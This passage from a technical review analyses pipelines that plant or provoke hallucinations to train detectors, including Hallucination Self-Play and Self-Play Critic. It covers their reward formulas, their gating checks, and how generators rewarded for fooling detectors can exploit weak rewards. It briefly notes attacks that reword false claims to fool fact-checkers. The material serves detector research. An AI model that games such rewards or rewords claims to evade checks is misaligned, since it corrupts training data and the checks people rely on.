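All these pipelines plant errors. Two others provoke them.

In *A Framework for Scalable and Controlled Hallucination Data Collection*, an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, Liang (2025) uses three language-model agents to revise a prompt from RAGTruth repeatedly until a target model hallucinates. For example, the agents might change "When does the museum close?" to "Why does the museum close on Mondays in July?" and see whether the model accepts the false premise.

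With GPT-4o, the method produced logical inconsistencies in 96% of cases and unverifiable outside information in 92%. In smaller trials with other models, it succeeded more than 70% of the time. Simply prompting for an error worked much less often. The most effective revisions differed between topics and models.

The target model produces the errors itself, but in response to prompts that ordinary users didn't write. A detector trained on the results may learn to recognize failures that occur mainly under trick questions.

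In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) built the PsiloQA data set by having GPT-4o write questions and reference answers from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages. Another 24 models answered the unaltered questions without seeing the passages. GPT-4o then compared each response with the passage and the reference answer, and marked any words that were inconsistent with them.

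Filters removed 6,575 examples, including refusals, subjective questions and questions that made no sense without the passage. About 70,000 remained, most with one short marked span and roughly 14,000 with none. Labelling with GPT-4o cost $535. Rykov and colleagues estimate that human labelling of the question-answering part of RAGTruth, which is less than a tenth of the size, cost about $3,000.

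They compared the two collections by training the same 307-million-parameter model on each and measuring intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of characters marked in both the detector's output and the reference, divided by the number marked in either. If an annotator marks "throughout the year" and a detector marks "on Mondays throughout the year", the IoU is 19 / 30, or 63%.

| Test set | Trained on RAGTruth questions | Trained on English PsiloQA |
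|---|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM (English) | 40.3% | 58.5% |
| HalluEntity | 28.1% | 30.8% |
| FAVA-Bench | 14.5% | 14.3% |

PsiloQA's large lead on Mu-SHROOM, a collection of model answers in which people marked spans, has at least two explanations besides data quality. PsiloQA's English part has nearly 23,000 examples, while RAGTruth has about 5,000. The models that answered PsiloQA's questions also produced Mu-SHROOM's answers, so the detector had already trained on their typical mistakes.

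Withholding the document also changes the kind of mistake a model makes. A model that hasn't seen the notice might say that the museum closes on Tuesdays, while one that has seen it is more likely to misread it, for example by extending the winter closing to the whole year. A RAG application mostly needs to detect the second kind of error, which PsiloQA's method doesn't specifically produce.

When a pipeline plants an error, it records what it changed, so the label is reliable even if the change is too subtle for any current model to notice. However, the kinds of error depend on the prompt and the generator. Provoked errors are mistakes a model really made, but someone has to find them afterwards, and the hardest ones are the most likely to be mislabeled. In PsiloQA, for example, if GPT-4o overlooks an error, the pipeline labels the answer as clean, and a detector trained on it learns to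 overlook the same kind of error.

Zhang and colleagues plant errors by rewriting a chatbot's own responses, so the planted change is known and the surrounding text is still the chatbot's. But the original response may contain other errors that nobody has labelled.

### How far people checked the labels

The pipelines save money by avoiding human labelling, so their human checks are small or absent. Two of the figures below are kappa values, which measure agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

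| Pipeline | What set the training label | Human check of those labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Instruction to ChatGPT | None reported for the 30,000 planted errors | Kappa 0.81, but on 5,000 separate, unaltered ChatGPT replies |
| Zhang and colleagues | Instruction to GPT-4 | 100 responses with their rewrites | Not reported; kappa 0.58 for the separate test set |
| Xie and colleagues | Instruction to the generator | None reported | None reported |
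| Qiu and colleagues | Record of the edit, after scoring by three models | 100 examples from each of four subsets | Not reported |
| Liu and colleagues | Four models' combined judgements | None reported | None reported |
| Liang | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract |
| Rykov and colleagues | GPT-4o | 100 English answers, three annotators | IoU 77% between annotators, 71% between their combined marks and GPT-4o |

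Three people labelled each of HaluEval's 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies, with a kappa of 0.81, and found hallucinations in 977 of them. The planted errors are in a separate part of the collection, so this agreement provides no evidence about them.

Rykov and colleagues' check supports PsiloQA's English spans fairly well, since GPT-4o agreed with the annotators nearly as well as they agreed with one another. The check doesn't cover the other 13 languages, where GPT-4o may be less reliable.

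In HALUCHECK, the reviewers judged about 98% of the text changes valid in each language. For agent records, they judged 92% valid in English and 84% in Chinese. The reviewers could see what the pipeline had changed, so their task was much easier than finding an error unaided. The check therefore mainly tests the planted change and is less likely to reveal other mistakes in the text.

Zhang and colleagues checked both halves of their data and found far more wrong labels in the clean half. Of 100 responses rewritten to contain an error, 5 were still faithful, while 49 of the 100 rewritten to be faithful were not. In the second group, GPT-4 had repaired only 11 of the 59 flawed originals and had introduced an error into one of the 41 good ones. If a training set contained equal numbers of both kinds, about 27% of its labels would be wrong.

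The detector trained on this data still performed best in their comparison, so a large share of wrong labels doesn't necessarily ruin a detector. Wrong labels probably do lower its performance, though. When the team used the original responses as clean examples instead of the repaired ones, 59% of the clean labels would have been wrong by the same standard, and the detector's macro-F1 fell from 0.762 to 0.683.

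Even the 5% mislabeling rate among the planted errors would rise to 19% if a pipeline kept only those a detector missed, assuming the same 80% recall and 10% false-alarm rate as in the earlier example.

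## Training a generator and a detector against each other

The generators in one-pass pipelines get no feedback on which of their errors are hard to detect. As the detector improves, those errors become too easy to improve it much further, and running the pipeline again only produces similar ones. Hallucination Self-Play (HSP), the closed loop built by Yang and colleagues, trains the generator as well. The generator gets a higher reward when the detector fails, so it learns to produce errors that are hard for that particular detector. Such texts are also the most likely to be mislabelled, and much of HSP's design is for checking that they really contain errors.

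### How the loop runs

The generator and the detector start from the same base model, which is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the main results. The two copies are then trained separately and exchange only texts and scores.

The generator starts with only a prompt. Given a question and some passages, it must write a confident, natural-sounding answer that contradicts the passages or goes beyond them. The prompt doesn't specify how, because Yang and colleagues wanted training against the detector to produce a variety of errors.

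The detector gets a "cold start", a first stage of supervised fine-tuning that teaches it the task before reinforcement learning begins. The team built two versions. One outputs only a list of hallucinated spans, with an empty list meaning that the answer is faithful, and it learns from the spans people marked in RAGTruth. The other writes a reasoning trace before the list, but RAGTruth has no traces to learn from. Developers often take traces from a larger model, as the makers of the detector FaithLens did. Yang and colleagues took them from the base model itself by rejection sampling, which means producing many outputs and keeping those that pass a test:

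1. The base model reads a document and a response from RAGTruth and writes several traces, each ending in a list of spans.
2. The pipeline compares each list with the spans that people marked.
3. It discards every trace that missed a marked span.
4. The base model trains on the remaining traces.

This test checks only the final list, so a trace with confused reasoning passes if the list contains the right words. As described, the test also lets a trace mark too much. In the museum example, marking the whole answer would pass because it covers "throughout the year". A clean response has no spans to cover, so a false alarm would also pass unless the team applied another filter. The resulting detector nevertheless flagged too little. Averaged over RAGTruth's three tasks, it caught only 59.1% of the flawed responses, while 79.6% of its alarms were right.

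After the cold start, each round of self-play has four steps:

1. Freeze the detector, and train the generator to write errors that the detector often misses.
2. Freeze the generator, and have it answer questions from HotpotQA, a collection whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.
3. Score these answers with the frozen detector and keep those with a positive reward. Add faithful answers by the base model to balance them.
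4. Train the detector on the mixture.

Both models learn through GRPO, with eight attempts per example. The detector gets one point for a correct verdict on the whole answer, so it can earn the full point on a flawed answer even if it marks the wrong words. Scoring the marked spans would give it more information, but the generator would then have to record exactly which words it had falsified, and Yang and colleagues consider small models too unreliable for that. Their RAGTruth results measure only the verdicts, so they don't show how often the detector reaches a correct verdict but marks the wrong words.

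### The generator's reward

To score a planted error, the pipeline runs the frozen detector on it ten times with random sampling, so the verdicts can differ. If c is the share of tries in which the detector catches the error, the generator's basic reward is

reward = 1 − c if c is above 0, and 0 if c is 0.

The reward is 0.7 for an error caught in three of the ten tries, and zero for an error caught every time or never. The highest possible reward is 0.9, for an error caught only once.

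The formula seems to push the generator towards errors that the detector hardly ever catches. But ten tries are a small sample, and an error with a 10% chance of detection escapes all ten tries 35% of the time. If each try independently catches the error with probability p, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^10,

which peaks at 0.70 when p is about 23%. An error at that level has a 13% chance of producing no GRPO update in a group of eight attempts, compared with 43% for an error at 10%. The reward therefore suits the detector's training better than the formula suggests.

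The weakness of this reward is that faithful answers can earn it too. If the detector wrongly flags a faithful answer in 10% of tries, that answer earns 0.55 on average. A real error that the detector catches 80% of the time earns 0.20. Without a check that its answers contain real errors, the generator would earn more by answering faithfully.

HSP has two such checks, or "gates", and a response has to pass only one of them:

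- **Answer gate:** the correct answer, as stored in HotpotQA, does not appear in the response. A program looks for the exact words, and the base model looks for aliases and other variants.
- **Entity gate:** the response contains a named entity that is in neither the question nor the passages. A standard entity recogniser from the software library spaCy makes the comparison. It recognises people, places and organisations, but also dates and numbers.

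If a response fails both gates, the pipeline reverses the sign of its reward. It also gives a fixed penalty of −1 to refusals and evasive answers, which would otherwise pass the answer gate by leaving the answer out. The prompt for detecting evasion uses the example of a question about the year an English chemist died. A response that names the chemist, William Crookes, but gives no year is evasive, while one that gives the wrong year is a hallucination.

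| Detector's alarms in ten tries | Response passes a gate | Response fails both gates | Response is evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A faithful answer that the detector never flags gets a reward of 0, although Yang and colleagues describe the reversed sign as a penalty for responses that aren't hallucinated. A real error that the detector always catches also gets 0, so with a strong detector the reward barely favors obvious errors over plain correct answers. This slows the generator's learning but doesn't put wrong labels into the detector's training data, because the pipeline keeps only responses with a positive reward.

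### How the gates can err

The gates take less work than checking every statement against the passages, but each can let bad data through or reject good data. The examples below use the museum notice again. For the first four, the question is which day the museum closes in winter, and the stored answer is "Monday". For the last, the question is whether a 12-year-old gets in free, and the stored answer is "yes".

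| Response | Real error? | What the gates do |
|---|---|---|
| "It closes on Tuesdays." | Yes | Both gates correctly pass it. |
| "It closes on Mondays, and visitors under 16 pay full price." | Yes | Both reject it: the right day is there, and no name, date or number is new. |
| "It closes on Mondays, and the café stays open." | Yes | Both reject it for the same reason. |
| "It closes on Mondays for six months of the year." | No | The entity gate passes it because "six months" isn't in the notice. |
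| "A 12-year-old pays nothing." | No | The answer gate may pass it because the word "yes" is missing. |

The last kind of mistake can occur in practice because some HotpotQA questions have yes/no answers. The base model is supposed to recognise variants of the stored answer, but it is prompted to check whether the response mentions "the same entity", which makes sense for a name but not for "yes".

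The errors that both gates reject may matter more, because they determine what the generator learns to write. Zhang and colleagues found that a chatbot's own errors far more often add an attribute to something already mentioned than introduce a new person, place or thing. The entity gate mainly recognises the second, rarer kind. A response with an added attribute can earn a reward if it also leaves out the correct answer, but not if it answers the question correctly and then adds an unsupported detail. HSP therefore trains its generator mostly to get the main answer wrong.

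The same shortcut affects the faithful half of the training data. The pipeline instructs the base model to answer strictly from the passages, then filters its answers against the stored ones. An answer with the right day and an invented café could pass this filter, and the detector would learn to label such answers as faithful. Yang and colleagues call the remaining noise acceptable but give no figure for it. In Zhang and colleagues' data, which had no such filter, nearly half of the supposedly faithful rewrites contained an error.

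*AtomEval* (2026) sets a stricter standard for attacks on fact-checking models, in which an attacker rewords a false claim until the fact-checker no longer rejects it. A rewording is valid only if the evidence still refutes the claim for the same reason as before. This excludes claims that fool the fact-checker by becoming true or by dropping the detail that made them false. The standard requires an original false claim for comparison, which HSP lacks because its generator writes answers from scratch.

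### What happens without the gates

To test the gates and the penalty, Yang and colleagues trained a smaller generator, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with and without them and had each version answer 500 new questions. They counted the responses with a positive reward and read ten responses from each to see how many were really hallucinated.

| Version | Kept for training | Average reward | Really hallucinated |
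|---|---|---|---|
| Full HSP | 91 of 500 | 0.288 | 9 of 10 |
| No penalty for evasion | 277 of 500 | 0.333 | 7 of 10 |
| No gates | 500 of 500 | 1.000 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 500 of 500 | 1.000 | 0 of 10 |

Without the gates, the generator apparently stopped writing errors altogether, so every response would have entered the training data with the wrong label. Ten responses are enough to show a failure this complete, but not to establish how clean the full system's data are. Its 9 correct labels out of 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, so of the 91 responses it kept, almost none or as many as 40 could have a wrong label. The sample is also too small to show that the penalty for evasion improved the data, since the 7 out of 10 correct without it is compatible with a true rate of 35% to 93%.

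The average reward of 1.000 doesn't fit the published formula. With ten tries, the maximum reward is 0.9, and a response that the detector never flags gets 0, so the pipeline shouldn't keep it. The most likely explanation is that this experiment used the simpler reward 1 − c, without the exception for errors the detector never catches. A faithful answer that the detector never flags would then get exactly 1, which matches both the average and the count of 500. Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

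If that explanation is right, the experiment shows that the simpler reward needs the gates, but doesn't directly test whether the published reward needs them. The exception for errors the detector never catches would remove the reward for faithful answers that the detector always accepts, but not for those it occasionally flags. The generator could therefore still gain by writing correct answers that confuse the detector.

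The gates also increase the computation needed to produce the data. Each training stage uses 10,000 examples, so it needs about 5,000 hallucinated ones. If its yield stayed at 91 in 500, the generator would have to write about 27,500 responses, and scoring them all would take 275,000 detector runs.

HSP's ablation covers only the generator, so it doesn't show how the bad data would affect a detector. *SPARED* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with images. The team trained an image editor to alter real photographs and a 9-billion-parameter model to tell the altered photographs from the originals. The editor earned a reward only if it fooled the detector and a separate model confirmed that it had followed its editing instruction. On a test set from another group, one round of this training raised the detector's accuracy from 72.1% to 76.0%. Without the instruction check, one round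 lowered accuracy to 66.7%.

The editor had learned to make smaller edits, and their median size fell by 27%. Trained on these barely altered photographs, the detector began to classify realistic images as fake, and the share of real photographs it correctly identified fell from 59.3% to 38.2%. The training labels were still correct, because the photographs had been edited, however slightly. A hallucination generator without gates produces false labels, so it would probably harm its detector more.

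### How much a gate can leak

Real gates are imperfect, and *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects training. In its experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model writes short Python programs and predicts their output. A gate admits a program to the training data only if the program runs and gives the same output twice.

With the gate in place, accuracy at predicting outputs rose from about 14% to 67–71%. It rose even when the model was rewarded only for agreeing with its other answers to the same problem. Without the gate, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward the team tried, including one that compared answers with the program's real output. The training data had filled up with programs whose output varies from run to run, so even a reward based on the real output provided little information.

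Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the invalid programs through, using the agreement reward:

| Invalid programs admitted | Accuracy at predicting outputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

The collapse is abrupt, and accuracy on test problems gives little warning of it. An earlier sign was the gap between the model's reward and its real accuracy on the training problems, which grew from 0.16 to 0.44 when 5% of invalid programs were admitted. The collapse did not show up in a broader test that included easier problems, where the average was still slightly above the starting level even with 40% admitted. Loosening the gate partway through training also lowered accuracy. When the team trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of invalid programs, accuracy after 500 steps was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% when the gate stayed strict.

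These thresholds don't carry over directly to HSP, whose detector is rewarded for matching the gates' labels, not for agreeing with itself. A second experiment used a toy language in which every valid expression has exactly one answer. Without a gate, a model rewarded for matching that answer stayed near its starting accuracy. A loop can apparently go without a gate if its labels are correct anyway. This doesn't apply to HSP, because its labels come from the gates, and running a program twice can't determine whether a passage supports an answer.

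### Two halves with different authors

HSP's training data have another possible weakness, which the gates don't address. The trained generator writes the hallucinated answers, and its prompt forbids copying sentences from the passages. The untrained base model writes the faithful answers, and its prompt tells it to keep strictly to the passages. If the faithful answers repeat more of the passages' wording, a detector can score better by treating copied wording as a sign of faithfulness. This construction artefact would cause false alarms on faithful paraphrases.

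Yang and colleagues don't test for this, but the image experiment shows such differences can matter. Bao and colleagues normally trained their detector on each altered photograph together with its original. When they replaced the originals with unrelated real photographs, a round of training raised accuracy by 1.1 points instead of 3.9. The detector had partly learned differences between the two collections, which didn't help on the test set.

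*DUEL* (2026), a self-play method for questions about images, has a model judge both a true claim and a nearly identical false one about the same picture. Text pipelines can use such pairs too. For the museum notice, the pair could be "closes on Mondays from October to March" and "closes on Mondays from October to May". Length, style and copied wording are almost the same in both, so a detector can't use them to tell which claim is false.

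### Results on RAGTruth

All the detectors in this table started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The figures are F1 scores for whole responses.

| Detector | Questions | Summaries | Data-to-text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without traces** | | | | |
| Fine-tuned on human labels | 75.3 | 69.9 | 91.5 | 78.9 |
| Then one round of self-play | 77.4 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 80.5 |
| **With self-generated traces** | | | | |
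| Cold start | 68.0 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 67.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 69.7 | 68.5 | 72.2 | 70.1 |
| Self-play, round 1 | 69.6 | 70.7 | 78.3 | 72.9 |
| Self-play, round 2 | 70.1 | 71.4 | 79.9 | 73.8 |
| Self-play, round 3 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 81.4 | 74.3 |

The detector without traces had the best result, improving by 1.6 points after one round. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, the same procedure raised the average from 77.3 to 78.4. RAG-HAT, an earlier detector that also learned from explanations written by GPT-4-turbo, scored 78.0.

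*Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports 900 test responses for each task, and the published recall figures fit a total of 943 flawed responses. Converted to counts on that basis, the percentages imply that the round of self-play helped the Qwen detector without traces catch roughly 805 flawed responses instead of 785, with about seven more false alarms. The improvement is consistent across both base models, but it is small, and the results table gives a single score for each setting, with no range over repeated runs. Nobody appears to have published a replication as of December 2026.

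The gains are larger for the detector with traces. After three rounds of self-play, it caught 113 more flawed responses than after reinforcement learning on human labels, but it also raised 45 more false alarms. Of the extra catches, 93 were on the data-to-text task, although self-play used only questions about Wikipedia passages. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasoning learned from those questions carries over to other tasks.

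A simpler explanation is that the detector had been flagging too few responses, and self-play made it flag more. On data-to-text, recall rose from 55.1% after the cold start to 77.2% after three rounds, while precision fell from 90.6% to 86.1%. Nearly two-thirds of the responses in that task are flawed, so additional flags are usually correct and F1 rises quickly. On question answering, where fewer than a fifth of responses are flawed, recall rose by more than twelve points but precision fell by about six, and F1 rose by only 3.1 points. Comparing the detectors at the same false-positive rate would help separate the effect of better reasoning from that of a lower threshold, but the published results don't include this.

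Even after three rounds, the detector with traces scored 74.3, while ordinary fine-tuning without traces scored 78.9. The detector with traces was slightly ahead on summaries but ten points behind on data-to-text. A developer who only needs a verdict would therefore do better with the simpler detector. The traces could still help a human reviewer, but this experiment did not measure their quality.

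Yang and colleagues instead emphasise that the detector with traces nearly equals GPT-4o, which scored 74.5 when prompted to reason first. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so this is weak evidence of how the detector compares with the large models of late 2026. The newer models they tested scored lower, with 72.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 69.6 for Qwen3-32B.

GPT-4o and the self-play detector also make different errors despite their similar F1 scores. On average, GPT-4o caught 83.1% of the flawed responses and the self-play detector caught 72.4%, but 77.2% of the self-play detector's alarms were correct, compared with 68.3% of GPT-4o's. The self-play detector's higher precision may come partly from training on RAGTruth's labels, whereas GPT-4o had only a prompt. A model trained on those labels learns what the annotators counted as hallucination, for example whether they flagged plausible details that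 the source doesn't mention.

### Whether the generator has to keep learning

A detector might improve during self-play simply because it trains for longer on more data. Measuring the effect of updating the generator requires a comparison with a detector that gets similar training from a fixed generator. Yang and colleagues report no such comparison, so their results don't show how much of the improvement comes from those updates.

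Bao and colleagues made the comparison with images. After the first round, they continued training the detector in several ways and tested it on two external datasets, one of which is also used to score explanations.

| Further training | Accuracy on first collection | Accuracy on second collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 85.7% |
| Same altered photographs, 4.7 times the budget | 74.3% | 88.0% |
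| New photographs, untrained editor, 7.1 times the budget | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| One round against a trained editor | 76.0% | 87.6% |
| Two rounds against a trained editor | 79.5% | 92.2% |

Training the detector for two rounds against an editor that was also learning worked better than training it for longer or on new photographs. But after only one round, the advantage was small on the first collection and absent on the second. The detector that kept training on the same photographs peaked early and then declined, as it became increasingly likely to call real photographs fake.

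A detector's average accuracy can improve while its accuracy on particular kinds of error falls. In the final round, the image detector's accuracy rose for nine of ten unfamiliar families of image generator, but fell from 86.5% to 73.1% for the tenth. Bao and colleagues attribute this to their editor's reward, which is all or nothing and doesn't control the difficulty of the fakes for each family. HSP's reward does adjust for difficulty, but only one answer at a time. If wrong dates worked well against the detector, nothing in the reward would make the generator produce other errors too. Yang and colleagues report results by task and not by type of error, so their results wouldn't show a loss of this kind.

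The benefit of further rounds seems to shrink quickly. HSP's detector with traces gained 5.5 points over its cold start in the first round, 0.9 in the second and 0.5 in the third. In *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), which plants errors in long image captions through repeated exchanges between an injector and a detector, most of the increase in difficulty came within the first two exchanges.

One reason may be that the generator runs out of new material. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, even with a strict gate, fewer than 1% of the programs the model proposed late in the run qualified for training. Accuracy rose rapidly for the first 160 steps, then more slowly as the model practised on stored problems, and stopped rising after about 440. Admitting invalid programs didn't extend the learning. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems, which in HSP would mean new documents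 and questions.

### How much outside supervision HSP uses

Yang and colleagues describe HSP as working without external supervision. This is true in the sense that no larger model writes the errors or the traces, and that nobody wrote reasoning for the detector to imitate. But human work enters the system in several places:

| Human contribution | Use in HSP |
|---|---|
| Hallucinated spans marked in RAGTruth | Teach the detector without traces, and select traces for the other version |
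| Questions and passages in HotpotQA | Provide the material for both hallucinated and faithful answers |
| Correct answers in HotpotQA | Operate the answer gate and filter the faithful answers |
| Annotated text used to train spaCy's entity recogniser | Operates the entity gate |

The detector learns from RAGTruth's training set before being tested on RAGTruth's test set, so the experiments show that self-play can improve a detector already trained on human labels, but not that it can replace those labels.

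Needing known answers also limits where developers can use the method. A hospital that wants a detector for summaries of patient records would first need questions about those records, with reliable answers. The answer gate wouldn't work on the summaries themselves, because a summary has no single correct answer for a program to look for. The entity gate would catch only invented names, dates and numbers.

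*MARCH* (2026) uses a different closed loop that suggests a possible substitute. It trains one model to answer questions from retrieved documents and to check its own answers. When checking, the model answers questions from the documents without seeing its earlier answer, so that answer can't influence it. The training is meant to make the model hallucinate less, not to produce a separate detector, but the same check could serve as a gate. Given the false statement that the museum closes on Mondays throughout the year, the pipeline could ask the checker in which months the museum closes on Mondays and compare its answer with the statement. This wouldn't require a stored answer, and it would catch an error that both of HSP's gates can miss. But the label would depend on the checker reading the notice correctly, and if the checker comes from the same base model as the detector, the two may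 misread the same passages.

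## A contest over single reasoning steps

Hallucination Self-Play decides whether a planted error is real by looking for a stored answer and for new names. In mathematics, a planted error can instead be tested by continuing the solution from the altered step and checking whether it still reaches the right answer. Self-Play Critic (SPC), which Chen and colleagues published in April 2025, is a closed loop built on this test. Its generator alters one step of a worked solution. Its detector, the "critic", reads the problem and the solution up to that step, and judges whether the step is correct.

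Models that score individual steps are usually called process reward models. Developers use the scores to reward sound reasoning during training, or to make a model redo a bad step before it continues. They can use SPC's critic for the second purpose, but it writes a short explanation and a verdict instead of a score.

### How a correct step becomes a wrong one

In one of SPC's published examples, the task is to convert the binary number 1011001 to base 4. The solution groups the binary digits into pairs, converts each pair, and combines the results into 1121. The generator picks "calculation error" from a list of error types and rewrites the last step to give 11121. The critic compares 11121 with the pairs, finds the extra digit, and wins the exchange.

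Both models start as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The generator first learns from PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of 800,000 human-labeled solution steps, which includes correct and incorrect steps that continue the same partial solution. Given such a pair, GPT-4 describes how to turn the correct step into the incorrect one, choosing from five error types: faulty logic, miscalculation, misread conditions, wrong rules or formulas, and a wrong approach. The generator trains on about 13,000 of these examples.

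A round of self-play then runs as follows:

1. Three solver models, of 7 to 32 billion parameters, write solutions to PRM800K's training problems.
2. The pipeline picks a step from each solution that reached the right answer, and the generator alters it.
3. The solver continues several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The pipeline keeps the pair only if the results differ sharply.
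4. The critic judges each surviving altered step four times. It also judges some correct steps.
5. Both models train on the outcomes.

The critic gets +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The generator gets +1 only if its altered step passes the solver's test and fools the critic, and −1 otherwise. A third of the generator's training examples are alterations that earned +1, a third are errors the critic caught, and a third are alterations that failed the solver's test.

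### Testing an error by its consequences

The pipeline keeps a pair if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time after the original step and never after the altered one. The first condition matters because a solver can fail on a hard problem regardless of the step. Chen and colleagues don't report how many times the solver continued from each step. They report generating four solutions per problem to measure its difficulty, and 16 for problems of medium difficulty, so the table uses those numbers. If the solver's true success rate after the altered step is p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n.

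| True success rate after the altered step | Chance of no success in 4 attempts | Chance of no success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.4% | under 0.001% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.002% |
| 25% | 32% | 1% |
| 10% | 66% | 19% |

A harmless rewording should rarely pass, because it leaves the solver's success rate unchanged. For it to pass, the solver would have to do well from the original step and then fail every time from the reworded one. Whatever the success rate, the chance of this is at most 2.3% with four attempts from each step, and under two in a million with 16.

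True but unhelpful steps are a bigger risk. If a correct step leads towards a dead end and the solver recovers only one time in ten, the step has a 66% or 19% chance of passing as an error, according to the table. The list of error types even encourages such steps, since its example of a wrong approach is an incomplete solution, which needn't contain anything false.

The same arithmetic means that the pipeline discards some real errors. An error that the solver corrects half the time has a 6% chance of passing the check with four attempts and almost no chance with 16. A false remark that no later step uses will also fail. The check therefore selects for errors that ruin the solution, and the generator is penalised for writing any other kind. Which errors ruin the solution also depends on the solver, since a 32-billion-parameter model may recover from a slip that a 7-billion-parameter model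 does not.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared a simpler version of this test with the human labels in PRM800K. This version labels a step correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and incorrect if none does. Across seven solvers, it matched the human labels only 61% to 67% of the time. It can mislabel both correct and incorrect steps, because a solver can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a good one. As *SCAN* (2025) also points out, the labels depend partly on the model that completes the solution. General-purpose solvers of up to 32 billion parameters gave less accurate labels than mathematical solvers of 1.5 billion.

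SPC should have fewer wrong labels than that. Its 75% condition removes many cases in which the solver would have failed anyway, and SPC discards altered steps that the solver repairs instead of labeling them correct. But its correct examples are unaltered steps from solutions that reached the right answer, and some of those solutions may contain a mistake that the solver later fixed. Chen and colleagues report no human check of either kind of label, but they have released the training data, so others could check it.

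Such mistakes can greatly weaken a detector. Xie and colleagues used a language model to find successful continuations that had explicitly corrected the step in question, and stopped counting them as evidence that the step was right. A 7-billion-parameter detector trained on the original labels had an average F1 of 30.4 at finding errors in solutions. Training on the corrected labels raised this to 44.3, and further rounds of using the detector to revise labels that strongly conflicted with its predictions raised it to 57.4.

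### Where the critic's explanations came from

PRM800K has human verdicts but no explanations suitable for training the critic, so Chen and colleagues had two other models write them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model R1, wrote a long critique of each step. These critiques were repetitive and often lacked a clear verdict, so GPT-4o rewrote them in a fixed format: a summary of the solution so far, a critique of the last step, and a conclusion. The pipeline kept the 21,800 critiques whose conclusion matched the human verdict.

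Like the filter in Hallucination Self-Play, this one checks only the final verdict, so a critique that guessed correctly can pass. On PRM800K's test steps, the distilled R1 model gives the right verdict 71.4% of the time. If it either knew the verdict or guessed between the two options at random, it would know 43% of the verdicts and guess another 29% correctly, so 40% of the critiques that pass the filter would be guesses. The real share is probably lower, because partial understanding also raises accuracy, but the paper doesn't measure it.

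When rewriting the draft, GPT-4o was also instructed to leave out the exploration that led to the verdict and to write the explanation as though it had never seen the draft. The critic therefore learns to state in a few sentences a conclusion that its teacher needed a long search to reach.

SPC's paper describes the method as eliminating manual step-level annotation, which is true of the self-play rounds. Both models learn from PRM800K's human labels before those rounds begin.

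### What self-play changed

The main test uses ProcessBench, a collection of solutions by 12 language models in which people marked the first mistake. The models made these mistakes naturally, without anyone planting them. Chen and colleagues took 1,700 correct steps and 1,700 incorrect ones, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Average score on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before any training | 62.8% |
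| GPT-4o with a prompt | 70.1% |
| Distilled R1 model with a prompt | 75.2% |
| Initial critic | 70.8% |
| Critic after one round of self-play | 76.8% |
| Critic after two rounds | 77.7% |

The initial critic did worse than the model whose critiques it had learned from, but after one round of self-play it did better. The second round added only 0.9 points, less than the sampling error of about 1.4 points on a test this size.

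Results on two other collections show how the critic's behaviour changed:

| Test set | Critic | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Initial | 67.8% | 74.2% | 71.0% |
| PRM800K | One round | 59.4% | 86.1% | 72.8% |
| PRM800K | Two rounds | 74.8% | 76.9% | 75.8% |
| DeltaBench | Initial | 45.9% | 64.0% | 54.9% |
| DeltaBench | One round | 68.4% | 49.3% | 58.8% |
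| DeltaBench | Two rounds | 68.2% | 52.8% | 60.5% |

DeltaBench contains long solutions from reasoning models such as R1, which are unfamiliar to the critic because SPC's solvers write short ones. After two rounds of self-play, the average on DeltaBench rose by 5.6 points, but the critic caught only about 407 of the 771 wrong steps, compared with 493 before self-play. The average rose because the critic accepted about 172 more correct steps.

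The critic got better at distinguishing wrong steps from correct ones. At first it flagged 64.0% of the wrong steps and 54.1% of the correct ones, and after two rounds this gap had grown from 10 points to 21. But if only one step in ten were wrong, about 16% of the steps it flagged would be wrong, up from 12%. A developer who cared mainly about missed errors might prefer the initial critic, which missed fewer, but the average alone doesn't show this.

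The first round also made the critic flag more steps on PRM800K but fewer on DeltaBench, which a single shift in its threshold can't explain. The planted errors came from short solutions to PRM800K's own problems, so the critic may have learned what mistakes look like in those solutions and missed mistakes that look different in long ones.

Chen and colleagues also used the critic to guide solvers, which had to rewrite any step it rejected, up to five times. Accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 78.0% to 83.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and from 87.7% to 92.3% for the distilled R1 model. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, accuracy rose from 14.4% to 17.7% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct but fell from 53.8% to 52.6% for the R1 model.

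### Opponents of similar strength

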